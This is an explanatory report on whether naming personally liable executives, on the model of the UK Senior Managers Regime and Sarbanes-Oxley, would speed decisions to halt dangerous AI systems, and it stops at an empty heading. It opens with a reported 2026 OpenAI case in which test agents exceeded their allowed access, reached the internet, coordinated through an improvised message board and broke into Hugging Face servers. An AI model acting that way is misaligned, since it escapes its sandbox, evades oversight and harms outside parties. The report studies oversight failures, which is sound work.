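# Named accountable executives for AI, and the lessons of the UK Senior Managers Regime and Sarbanes-Oxley

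## What it means to make a named person answer for a system

An accountable-executive regime is a law or rule under which a named individual answers personally for a defined area of a firm's activity. The two best-known examples come from finance. Since 2016, the United Kingdom's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) has required banks, and later most other financial firms, to tell regulators which senior manager answers for which part of the business. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign a statement that its financial reports are accurate, with penalties for signing falsely. These laws are relevant to AI, though they were not written with it in mind, because a misbehaving AI system can pose an old organisational problem in which several people see signs of trouble and several could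 stop the system, but it keeps running.

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 come close to that pattern. The system was an unreleased research model in internal cybersecurity tests, with lighter safeguards than the company's public products have. The model's agents (copies of it working through tasks with software tools) were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

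According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store that hosted the board. A security team blocked a route it knew about, rebuilt the store and let the tests resume. The leaders overseeing this work did not know what colleagues had seen in May. Within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, 22 days after the on-call staff let them continue.

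A halt decision is a decision to stop, suspend or withdraw an AI system that is running or about to be released. Deferral is when someone who could make a halt decision puts it off or leaves it to someone else. One explanation for deferral is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less duty to act when several people could. Psychologists have studied this mostly among bystanders to emergencies.

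It is hard to say how much of the OpenAI case was deferral. The on-call staff seem to have made a decision and misjudged it, while the leaders of the July response lacked a fact that others in the company had. Deferral best fits the weeks after late May, when a team had seen misbehaviour and the runs continued. But it is unclear from OpenAI's post whether anyone on that team could have stopped a run, or assumed that somebody else would. The difference matters for any remedy, because a personal penalty for deferring does not help when a warning never reaches the person who would be penalised, unless the penalty also pushes that person to look for warnings.

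In the technical report, as Axios quoted it, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same day it wrote "should have". The difference is mainly one of tone for a company, but it might largely decide the case against an executive whose liability depended on what someone in that role could reasonably have been expected to do.

### Responsibility, authority, capability and liability

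The phrase "the person in charge" combines responsibility, authority, capability and liability, which different people may hold. Responsibility belongs to the person whose job it is, and authority to whoever may act under the firm's rules. Capability belongs to whoever can technically act, because they hold the login and know which process to kill. Liability falls on whoever gets punished.

Suppose a retailer's AI agent for handling complaints starts giving out strangers' home addresses at two in the morning. The engineer on the night shift has the capability to stop it with one command, but under company rules only the product director, who is asleep, has the authority to do so. The head of customer data has responsibility for the agent's conduct under her job description, but she has no login and cannot give the engineer orders. The agent keeps running for hours. A regulator later fines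 the chief executive, who bears the liability despite never having heard of the agent.

Research on human oversight of AI makes similar distinctions, though not always the same ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides an overseer's ability to act into authority, skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with other overseers. It counts both access and permission as authority, which is sensible when designing an oversight job but obscures the problem of the night engineer, who has access without permission. Deferral belongs under willingness, which the framework ties to a person's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility. Someone can have everything else on the list and still wait, particularly as the framework also counts economic cost and reputational harm among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible. *Design Considerations for Human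 Oversight of AI* (2025) cites a shorter list from earlier work, in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Of these, a threat of punishment directly affects only the intentions.

Lawmakers can require some of these things without the others. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the human overseer of a high-risk system be able to bring it to a safe halt, through a stop button or something similar. *The Law of Stop* (2026) identifies this as the Act's only requirement for a built-in capacity to halt. Article 26 obliges the organisation using the system to give oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains. Neither article makes a named executive personally liable. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, only contracts can settle whether the human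 fallback is real until late 2027.

Liability can also fall on someone without control. *The Law of Stop* faults the usual thinking about oversight for pushing blame onto the frontline worker, for whom the scholars Elish and Hwang coined the term "liability sponge". Accountable-executive regimes are meant to place liability on the people who control budgets, staffing and rules instead. But an executive can also be a liability sponge if they answer for an AI system and cannot get it stopped.

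Most of OpenAI's fixes after the incident were technical: stricter isolation of test environments, wider monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and training meant to keep agents within their assigned tasks. Its changes to incident response, though, dealt with authority. The company promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the default when in doubt is now to stop. The company eventually wants shutdown to be fully autonomous for severe problems, and *The Law of Stop* likewise argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and only then calls a person. People would still have to choose the threshold in advance and approve the restart,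 so they would make some of the halt decision earlier and under less pressure.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI as a company over the incident, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit targets a problem every major AI lab faces.

### Accounting frauds and failed banks

Legislators made named individuals answerable after two episodes in which companies collapsed or needed rescue and senior people could say that the fault lay elsewhere. The American episode was a series of accounting frauds. Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001. WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted in June 2002 that it had booked billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investment, which made its losses look like profits. The following month Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which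 requires executives to sign for the accounts and so makes it harder for them to say later that the accounts were the accountants' responsibility.

The British episode was the banking crisis of 2008, in which the cash cost of rescuing banks peaked at £133 billion, more than £2,000 for every person in the country. In July 2012, after a further scandal over the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), found that top bankers had escaped accountability for failures on their watch by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Commission described diffusion of responsibility without using the term, writing that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere." Regulators already had to approve people for senior posts under the Approved Persons Regime,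 but the Commission judged that this had given a largely illusory impression of control, since in practice nobody held meaningful responsibilities that a regulator could point to. It called the result an "accountability firewall".

The failure of HBOS, a large British bank, in October 2008 shows how the firewall affected the regulator, then the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The FSA pursued one executive, Peter Cummings, and decided in 2010 not to investigate the chief executive, Andy Hornby. Andrew Green QC, the barrister who reviewed those decisions, explained them in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2015). An internal FSA paper had raised the difficulty of separating Hornby's behaviour from that of the head of risk and the finance director. Green thought that a written statement of each manager's responsibilities might well remove this obstacle, which he did not consider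 the main one. He put more weight on the enforcement staff's fear of losing cases, and he expected that proving a senior banker personally culpable would always be very hard.

Part of his evidence also resembles the OpenAI case. Two or three junior FSA employees had asked why the chief executive was not under investigation, but their seniors never took up the question. The head of the FSA was apparently never told that the legal threshold for investigating Hornby had been met.

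Andrew Tyrie, the Commission's chairman, had compared the banking failures to *Murder on the Orient Express*, in which every suspect contributes to the killing and nobody is responsible. A writer in the New Statesman (2013) used the same comparison to question the Commission's plan, asking how anyone could prove who was responsible, if everyone contributed, without jailing the whole management. The Commission proposed to settle this beforehand by making a designated person keep the responsibility even after delegating the work or putting the decision to a committee. This gets round the problem of many hands, but it can be unfair, because one person may then answer for what others did.

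### Designation, signature and sanction

What came out of both episodes has three parts: designation in advance, a signed statement and a personal sanction.

Designation fixes responsibility before anything has gone wrong, while nobody yet has a motive to describe their own job narrowly. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted a bank to assign every key activity and every key risk to a specific senior person, and to allow sharing only where a duty came with the office, as with non-executive directors. A senior person could not report to anyone in the UK organisation who was outside the regime, which would make it harder to put up a figurehead. On leaving, the holder would write a handover certificate listing the issues a successor should know about. (A certificate of that kind, passed from the May observers to the July responders, is roughly what OpenAI lacked.)

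Britain and the United States require different kinds of signed statement, and the difference matters for AI. In Britain, a statement of responsibilities, filed with the regulator, sets out what a senior manager is responsible for. Because it describes a job, it can cover an emergency that nobody foresaw. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, executives certify that a report is accurate or that controls work. They do this on a fixed schedule, and each certification covers the position at that time, whereas an AI system may start to misbehave between two signatures. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) announced plans to repeal the detailed statutory provisions on the British statements and leave their content to the regulators' rulebooks.

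To hold senior people liable, the Commission proposed fines, restrictions on their responsibilities, bans from the industry, and a new criminal offence of reckless misconduct that could carry a prison sentence. If a regulator had already taken successful action against the firm, the senior person would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failing or limit its effects. The law did not necessarily adopt all of these proposals.

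None of the three parts gives anybody capability, and the named person has authority only if the firm provides it. The Commission recognised the problem with authority and asked that formal responsibilities match "the realities of power and influence within a bank". It said the new regime was meant to clarify responsibilities, improve governance within banks, and give regulators a sound basis for ordering remedies or taking enforcement action. These aims at most imply that someone would stop a dangerous activity sooner, so expecting that of a similar regime for AI goes beyond the stated purpose of the British one.

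### What evidence could settle

The central question is whether naming a personally liable executive would stop people putting off the decision to halt a dangerous AI system. The answer depends on whether the executive would act sooner and on how everyone else who can still see the warning signs would respond. They might report those signs more readily because they know whom to tell, or they might relax because the duty belongs to someone else.

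A direct test would randomly assign a liable executive to half of a large group of AI developers, then compare how long each developer took to stop a system after the first warning. Without such a test, the evidence is indirect. Researchers can use theory to work out the conditions under which a penalty would lead to an earlier halt, such as how likely and how large it must be relative to the cost of stopping, but not whether those conditions hold in any actual company. Laboratory experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because researchers can randomly assign people to be solely answerable or one of several. But participants typically decide within minutes, for small stakes, and don't risk their careers or a prison sentence.

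Statistical studies use real firms and real laws, but they can count only what leaves a record, such as corrected accounts, a bank's risk-taking or an executive's pay. A halt that came a month late usually leaves none. Big reforms also change many things at once, so it is difficult to separate the effect of personal liability from everything else that changed in 2002 or 2016.

Enforcement records show whether the threat is real. In *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, the legal scholar Buell (2024) examined more than 100 prosecutions brought since the 2008 crisis. A record of that size can show what happens when prosecutors pursue individuals, but not which frauds the fear of prosecution prevented. A short list of cases is also ambiguous, because managers may be behaving well or the regulator may be as afraid of losing as the FSA was over HBOS.

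Surveys and consultations collect opinions about a regime, often from people with a stake in it. The Treasury's proposals drew 58 responses, many from the firms and trade associations that bear the regime's costs. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) describes the regime as "widely regarded" as having made firms safer, which should count as opinion because it is a bank regulator's summary of views about its own rules.

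Of these sources, only case reports examine the halt decisions themselves, often hour by hour. They can show whether a person who could have stopped something knew they could, had permission, and waited. But they are written with hindsight, often by the organisation at fault. Almost all of them concern disasters, because a manager who stops a system in time rarely prompts an inquiry.

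## How the UK regime and Sarbanes-Oxley attach liability to a person

The SM&CR makes people answerable for how they run part of a firm, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley makes them answerable for statements they have signed. Someone who lets a harmful activity continue may therefore be personally liable in Britain without breaching Sarbanes-Oxley, as long as the company's reports are accurate.

Two regulators run the British regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015) describes three components. Senior managers need the regulators' approval, less senior people who could still do significant harm in their jobs need a certificate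 from their own firm, and conduct rules cover both groups and most other staff. The old Approved Persons Regime covered about 35,000 people at banks and PRA-regulated investment firms. The Treasury estimated that the same firms would have about 3,100 senior managers and 32,000 certified staff, so the regulators could concentrate on less than a tenth as many people.

### Approval, certification and conduct rules

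The regulators designate certain posts as senior management functions, including chief executive, finance director and head of risk. To fill one, a firm applies for approval, and the regulators check that the candidate is fit and proper. The application includes the candidate's statement of responsibilities, and the firm must submit a new one after any significant change. Banks also map how they divide responsibilities among individuals, which should reveal any area for which nobody is responsible.

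The regulators publish a list of prescribed responsibilities, such as making sure that the firm meets its own certification duties, and a firm must give each one to a senior manager. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), the most important factor in choosing that manager is whether they are the most senior employee or officer managing the area. A catch-all function covers whoever has overall responsibility for an area that the usual posts leave out, and the FCA expects its holder to be the most senior individual reporting to the board.

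People outside a firm may also have power over it, such as an executive at an overseas parent company. A separate function covers people elsewhere in the group who have significant influence over the firm's regulated business. In April 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority extended this function to controllers, meaning people with large ownership stakes, if they significantly influence the firm's day-to-day management. It also made explicit that it can identify such a person itself if the firm has not, although it expects to do so only exceptionally. This is perhaps the closest the regime comes to meeting the Parliamentary Commission's wish that formal responsibilities match real power.

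Firms, not regulators, vet certified staff. Every year, a firm must judge whether each person in a certified role is fit and proper and issue a certificate, which covers the person's fitness and not their work.

The conduct rules set basic standards, such as treating customers fairly. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is effectively controlled and complies with regulation, and that they delegate only to suitable people and supervise them. They must "disclose appropriately" any information a regulator would reasonably expect to be told. This gives them a duty to report problems outside the firm, but the regime is vague about how quickly they must do so. The guidance the FCA proposed in its consultation included the words "report the matter without delay", but the FCA removed them after firms objected.

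Under section 66 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulators can fine a person any amount they consider appropriate, publish a statement of the misconduct, put a time limit on the person's approval, or suspend it for up to two years. They can also attach conditions for up to two years, including an order to take or avoid a specified action. Section 56 separately lets them ban from the industry anyone who is not fit and proper. None of these sanctions involves prison. For recent misconduct, the regulator has six years from the day it first knew to begin proceedings, twice as long as for older cases.

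### The duty of responsibility

Section 66A, in *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities*, gives the FCA three grounds for finding someone guilty of misconduct. The person may have broken a conduct rule, or have been knowingly concerned in a breach by the firm. The remaining ground, which the regulators call the duty of responsibility, applies only to senior managers, and it is the part of the regime that comes closest to making someone answer for a system. The regulator has to prove four things:

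- The person was a senior manager of the firm at the time.
- The firm was then breaking a regulatory requirement, or continuing to break one.
- The person was then responsible for managing any of the activities in which the breach occurred.
- The person did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach "occurring (or continuing)".

Section 66B, also in *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities*, gives the PRA the same test for the firms it supervises.

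The words "or continuing" extend the duty to stopping a breach that has already begun. Suppose a bank's software starts adding an unlawful fee to thousands of mortgage accounts on 1 March, because of a fault that the head of mortgages could not have foreseen. She learns of it on 5 March but lets the software run until the end of the month, since switching it off would delay the monthly statements. Her ignorance may excuse the first four days but not the rest of the month. If she had left on 15 March, her successor would have become responsible for a breach that began before he arrived, and he would have had to act with some urgency to end it.

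She might not even have the first four days. The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) lists 18 considerations for judging whether a manager took reasonable steps. One is whether they dealt with an issue "in a timely and appropriate manner" once they were aware of it or should have been. Another is whether they failed to ensure adequate reporting, or to ask for an adequate explanation of issues in their area. A manager who arranges never to hear bad news is therefore in a weak position, which helps solve the problem of warnings that never reach the person who would be penalised.

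The guidance also addresses the excuses that bankers gave after 2008. A manager may delegate when reasonable, but only to someone competent and senior enough, and must then oversee the work. A manager who takes part in a collective decision must find out the relevant facts beforehand and contribute with reasonable care. A departing manager must take reasonable steps towards an orderly handover. One respondent asked the FCA to delete the point about handovers, arguing that many senior managers leave on bad terms and cannot arrange one. The FCA kept it and replied that its expectations would vary from case to case.

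To decide who was responsible, the FCA starts with the manager's statement of responsibilities and the firm's responsibilities map, but it can also use minutes, emails, telephone recordings and organisation charts to establish how the firm worked in practice. A manager therefore cannot avoid responsibility by keeping their statement narrow, and a manager with a broad statement might not be held responsible for work that colleagues had taken away from them.

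The test favours the manager in several respects. The standard is what a competent senior manager would have done at that time, in that individual's position and in all the circumstances, so later knowledge should not count against them. The FCA also considers whether they used reasonable care with the information they had and reached a reasonable conclusion. A manager who looks into a warning promptly and wrongly decides to carry on may well have done enough, but one who leaves it in their inbox for a fortnight probably has not. In principle, the law therefore treats misjudging whether to halt quite differently from deferring the decision, although a regulator will often struggle to tell from the records which happened.

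Senior managers are also protected because findings in proceedings to which they were not a party do not bind them. Firms often settle with the regulator and accept that they broke a rule, but a senior manager can still argue that the firm did nothing wrong. The regulator may then have to prove the firm's breach again.

The most serious limit on using this model elsewhere is that the duty of responsibility applies only when the firm has broken a requirement. A manager who allows a dangerous but lawful activity is not liable under the duty, however careless they have been. The duty's scope depends on the rest of financial regulation, which runs to thousands of pages and includes broad principles as well as detailed rules. In an industry with few binding rules, the same four elements would make managers liable for very little.

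### The reversed burden of proof

Parliament originally put the burden of proof for the last element on the senior manager. Under section 66A of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as it stood in March 2016, a senior manager was guilty of misconduct if the firm had broken a requirement in their area, unless they satisfied the FCA that they had taken reasonable steps. The regulator would have had to prove only the breach and the manager's responsibility for the activity. The Parliamentary Commission had recommended this kind of reversal of the burden of proof, and Parliament enacted it in 2013.

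The reversed burden of proof never took effect. In October 2015, five months before the regime was due to start, HM Treasury announced that the regulators would carry the burden after all. The Treasury kept the reversal out of force when the regime began on 7 March 2016, and *The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 (Commencement No. 1)* regulations brought in the present test on 10 May.

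The Treasury argued mainly that it would be disproportionate to make people in senior posts at small firms prove their innocence. It was planning to extend the regime from fewer than 1,000 banks, building societies and credit unions to the whole industry, which it estimated would add 580 insurers, 17,200 investment firms and 42,000 consumer credit firms. Most of these were much smaller than banks and had simpler hierarchies, so it was easier to see who was in charge. Some credit unions relied on volunteers to fill senior posts.

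That explains why small firms should be exempt from the reversal, but not why the largest banks, for which Parliament had designed it, should be too. For the banks, the Treasury argued instead for consistency, saying that a single rule would be fairer and would remove any temptation to move business to wherever the rules were softer.

Critics suspected that the change was made to please the banks. Andrew Tyrie, who had chaired the Parliamentary Commission, said it would be concerning if the change was "a response to special pleading from the banks", as TradeArabia reported in *Britain scraps 'guilty until proven innocent' rule for bankers*. Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, replied that the change was "one of process, not substance". In a debate on 15 December, which Parallel Parliament reproduces in *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [HL] Debate* (2015), an opponent of the change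 accused the government of breaking its promises to the public before the regime had begun.

A lawyer who advised senior managers wrote in CMS Law-Now's *Investigations and enforcement column* (2015) that the burden had worried them more than any other part of the new regime. They feared that regulators would scapegoat them to satisfy public pressure, even after being assured that competent managers who had taken reasonable steps had nothing to fear. The lawyer also expected managers to challenge the presumption in court, so it might not have survived in the form Parliament enacted.

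Bailey was right that the manager's obligation is the same in both versions. But the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is thin, as it often is after a banking failure. Under the reversed burden, each HBOS executive would have had to distinguish their own conduct from their colleagues', a task that otherwise fell to the regulator.

### A decision that causes a bank to fail

The Commission had also recommended making reckless misconduct a crime. Parliament created a narrower offence in section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, punishable by up to seven years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both.

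The offence requires a decision about how a bank or similar institution carries on its business. The senior manager must have taken the decision, agreed to it, or failed to take steps they could have taken to prevent it. When the decision was made, they must have been aware of a risk that carrying it out might cause the institution to fail. Their conduct must have fallen "far below" what could reasonably be expected of someone in their position, and carrying out the decision must have caused the failure.

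Each of these elements of the crime is much harder to prove than its counterpart in the duty of responsibility. The crime requires that the manager knew of the risk, whereas the duty covers managers who should have known about a problem. The bank must also fail, so a manager commits no offence if it stays solvent, even if the manager gambled with it or it did enormous harm to other people. Causation is also hard to prove, because banks tend to fail for several reasons at once, some of them outside any manager's control.

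Section 36 covers some omissions, since a manager can commit the offence by failing to prevent a decision, but it has no equivalent of the words "or continuing". If a board chose a risky strategy in January and the warnings arrived in June, a prosecutor could argue that pressing on was a fresh decision about how to run the business. That might work if the board discussed the warnings and voted to carry on. If nobody put the question to the board, it is hard to see what decision the manager failed to prevent. The offence therefore fits deferral least well when everyone leaves the matter alone.

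### The 2026 reforms

The government and both regulators want to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability. They split the work into two phases. The first consists of changes the regulators could make under their existing powers, most of which took effect on 24 April 2026, with the rest following in July and September. The second depends largely on new legislation.

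Much of the first phase concerns paperwork. For example, criminal record checks on candidates are now valid for six months instead of three, and firms can issue certificates by email. The FCA estimated that removing overlapping certifications would cut the number of certified roles by about 15%. It also raised some of the financial thresholds above which a firm faces the regime's fuller requirements by 30% to account for inflation.

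Firms used to have to tell the regulators about significant changes in a senior manager's responsibilities as they happened. They now have up to six months, and if there have been several changes they need send only the latest statement of responsibilities. The Prudential Regulation Authority first wanted to see every version, but it dropped this after most respondents who commented asked it to follow the FCA. Firms must still keep their own statements up to date at all times, so the record should exist, but the regulator may not hold it for part of the year. That slightly weakens the case for recording responsibility with an outsider before anything goes wrong.

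The other change lets temporary cover last longer. If a senior manager leaves unexpectedly or falls ill, someone without approval may fill the post. Previously the firm had 12 weeks to obtain approval for a candidate. Now it has 12 weeks to apply, and the stand-in can stay until the regulator decides, which the law allows to take another three months. A stand-in could therefore hold the post for nearly six months. The regulators have extended the senior managers' conduct rules to stand-ins, but the duty of responsibility apparently does not apply to them, because sections 66A and 66B define a senior manager as a person who has approval. The gap is likely to be shorter than six months, as the PRA's median time for deciding such cases fell from 62 days to 28 within a year.

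For the second phase, HM Treasury intends to remove the certification regime from the Act and let the regulators design something lighter in their rulebooks. A large majority of respondents favoured this, several because they thought the certificate had become a formality. A small minority thought certification reinforced a sense of personal accountability below the top level. The Treasury also plans to let firms fill some senior posts by doing their own assessment of the candidate and notifying the regulator. Managers appointed this way would have the same duties as those the regulator approves, so Parliament will presumably have to change the definition of a senior manager too.

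The regulators opened their consultations on 22 October 2026. The FCA estimates that the proposals could save firms £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). The Bank of England announced that far fewer roles would face enhanced checks (*Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime*, 2026). The trade body for insurers at Lloyd's of London wants the changes sooner (Recamara, *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul*, 2026). Lawyers have warned that notification could let unsuitable people through (Law360, *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*).

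Some respondents to the Treasury worried that if the regulators cut too many senior posts, some risks might have no clear owner, or the remaining senior managers might carry a disproportionate share of responsibility. The Treasury concluded that the regulators can already change the number of posts without new legislation, so the decision will be up to them.

The liability itself has not changed. The Treasury's package keeps the duty of responsibility, the section 36 offence and the regulators' power to make conduct rules, and the PRA decided not to expand its guidance on reasonable steps. If the second phase goes ahead as planned, fewer people will be vetted before they take up their roles, but senior managers will face the same liability as before.

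### What American executives sign

Sarbanes-Oxley applies to companies that file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Its certification duties fall on the chief executive and the chief financial officer, or whoever does those jobs under another title. Congress chose these posts and defined what their holders are accountable for, so there is no approval process or statement of responsibilities.

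Section 302 requires both officers to sign a certification four times a year, in each quarterly and annual report. Each certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading. A fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would care about it. The officers also certify that, as far as they know, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results.

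The rest of the certification makes it harder for executives to protect themselves by knowing as little as possible. The officers state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have designed them so that people elsewhere in the company will bring the officers material information. An officer who has set up no way for that information to reach them has signed a false statement, even if every figure in the accounts is correct. The officers also state that they have recently evaluated whether the controls work, and they give their conclusions in the report. They confirm that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls.

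Section 302 has no penalty of its own. The SEC enforces it through civil cases and can seek fines and orders barring a person from serving as an officer or director of a public company. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court confirmed that the SEC can sue an executive for signing a false certification as well as for failing to sign one.

Criminal liability comes from section 906, which requires the two officers to certify, in a separate and shorter statement, that the report fully complies with the securities laws' reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

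Congress did not define "knowingly" or "willfully", and it is not obvious how someone could certify a defective report knowingly but not willfully. American courts often take "willfully" in criminal statutes to mean that the person knew they were acting unlawfully. On that reading, the higher penalty is for an officer who knew that signing was a crime, and the lower one is for an officer who knew only that the report was wrong. For either penalty, the prosecutor has to prove that the officer actually knew of the defect. Carelessness is not enough, although it would be under the British duty of responsibility.

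Section 304 works differently, because the officer's state of mind may not matter. If misconduct leads a company to break the reporting rules so seriously that it has to correct its published accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay the company for any bonus or other incentive or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the faulty accounts first came out, and for any profit they made from selling the company's shares in that time. A chief executive who received a $4 million bonus and made a $2 million profit on share sales in those 12 months would owe $6 million, even if correct accounts would have earned her most of the bonus.

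Section 304 does not specify whose misconduct must be involved, and the court in *SEC v. Jensen* held that it need not be the officer's own. An executive can therefore lose a year's incentive pay because subordinates committed a fraud the executive knew nothing about. The SEC can exempt people from repayment, and courts have held that only the SEC, not shareholders, can sue under the section. Since 2023, US stock exchanges have also required listed companies that correct their accounts to recover excess incentive pay from the previous three years from all their executive officers, whether or not anyone misbehaved.

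### Signatures further down

The chief executive of a company with 100,000 employees cannot personally check its accounts. Many companies have therefore adopted sub-certification, which the Act does not require. Before each report, the finance department sends forms to the heads of divisions, local finance managers and others who supply figures or run controls. Each person signs to confirm that their numbers are right, their controls worked and they have reported any fraud they know of, or writes down the exceptions. Senior staff resolve the exceptions or pass them upwards, and the chief executive and chief financial officer sign last.

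Sub-certifiers do not sign under sections 302 and 906, so those sections do not apply to them directly. Their employer can discipline or dismiss them for a false form, and other laws punish falsifying a company's books. The forms give the two officers who do sign grounds to believe the report and, later, evidence that they believed it.

The practice gives local managers a regular occasion to put a worry in writing, and makes it awkward to have said nothing. But if everyone signs because the person below them has signed, it can also spread responsibility across many people again, which the Act was meant to end. A chief executive who holds signed forms that report no problems has a good defence against a charge that requires proof of knowledge. The same forms would help a British senior manager less, since the FCA's guidance expects senior managers to oversee the people they delegate to and,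 where appropriate, to challenge what those people report.

Sarbanes-Oxley governs only what the company reports. Executives who learn that an activity is causing serious harm can describe it accurately in the next quarterly report and let it continue without breaking any of these sections. They might still stop it, because investors may react badly to the disclosure or because the activity breaks some other law. The table compares the provisions.

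| Provision | Who is named | What triggers liability | Mental state required | Penalty | Does an omission count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK duty of responsibility (sections 66A and 66B) | The approved senior manager responsible for the activity | The firm breaks a regulatory requirement and the manager did not take reasonable steps to avoid it | None; falling short of a reasonable standard is enough | Unlimited fine, public censure, suspension or conditions; a ban under a separate power | Yes, including failure to stop a continuing breach |
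| UK bank-failure offence (section 36) | A senior manager of a bank or similar institution | A decision causes the institution to fail | Awareness of the risk, with conduct far below what is reasonable | Up to 7 years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both | Yes, for failing to prevent the decision; doubtful for letting an earlier one run |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | A false certification, or none | Knowledge, for the accuracy of the report; the statements about controls carry no such qualification | Civil fines and a bar from serving as an officer or director | Yes, for material facts left out of the report; no, for failing to stop an activity |
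| Sarbanes-Oxley section 906 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Certifying a report that does not meet the requirements | Knowledge; willfulness for the higher penalty | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years | Only if it makes the signed certification false |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 304 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Misconduct leads the company to correct its accounts | None, according to *SEC v. Jensen* | Repayment of 12 months' incentive pay and share profits | The officer need not have done, or failed to do, anything |

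## Who answers for AI in UK financial firms

British regulators rely on the principle that whoever runs part of a firm also answers for the tools it uses, and they have never created a senior manager's post for AI. If an AI model had added the unlawful fee to those mortgage accounts, the head of mortgages would have faced the same four-part test. David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, told the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that somebody is "on the hook" for AI under the regime. The committee's chair suggested that this mainly meant the chief executive and the chief risk officer, and Geale replied that it could also be the head of a business unit.

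The duty of responsibility still applies only if the firm has broken a requirement, and few British financial rules mention AI. The Consumer Duty fills much of that gap for retail customers. Since 2023 it has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for them, so a firm can break it by letting an AI system treat them badly. The position is less clear when an AI system harms someone else. If a bank's AI agent broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agent did, the FCA would probably have to argue that the bank had failed to control its own systems.

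### The post that regulators did not create

In a joint discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (October 2022), the Bank of England and the FCA asked whether to create a senior management function for AI or to make AI a prescribed responsibility that each firm would give to an existing senior manager. A year later they reported that most respondents thought a new responsibility would not help, because firms were using AI in many departments for different purposes and existing statements of responsibilities already covered much of it. Some respondents asked instead for practical guidance on what reasonable steps meant for AI.

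The regulators have not created a senior manager post or a specific responsibility for AI. This surprises some firms, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a recruiter's guide, because every senior manager whose area uses AI is accountable for it and cannot leave that to an AI specialist.

There was a reasonable case for the post, because staff would have had an obvious person to warn and that person would have had time to learn the technology. But the AI manager would also have answered for systems in departments run by more powerful colleagues. Those colleagues might have resisted halting a system and then blamed the AI manager for the harm, making the manager a liability sponge.

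The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall in practice on the head of operations, who normally looks after technology, and on the chief risk officer. It also thinks the manager of any area that uses AI could be liable, and that pointing to colleagues in IT or risk is unlikely to protect that manager.

Suppose an insurer's AI system starts rejecting valid claims for flood damage. The head of claims answers for how the firm treats claimants, the head of operations for the technology and the chief risk officer for risk controls. The FCA could pursue any of them, but when complaints arrive, each could plausibly assume that one of the others is dealing with the problem. Although overlapping responsibilities make it less likely that nobody is liable, they can also recreate diffusion of responsibility.

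A firm can reduce the problem by writing down who may suspend each system. Addleshaw Goddard advises firms to consider where AI belongs on their responsibilities maps and to chart how staff should escalate problems. The FCA has left this for firms to settle. In September, the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarised an FCA review of how firms use the most capable AI models in their cyber defences. In that review, the FCA told firms to consider who owns decisions about that use.

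### A senior manager for model risk

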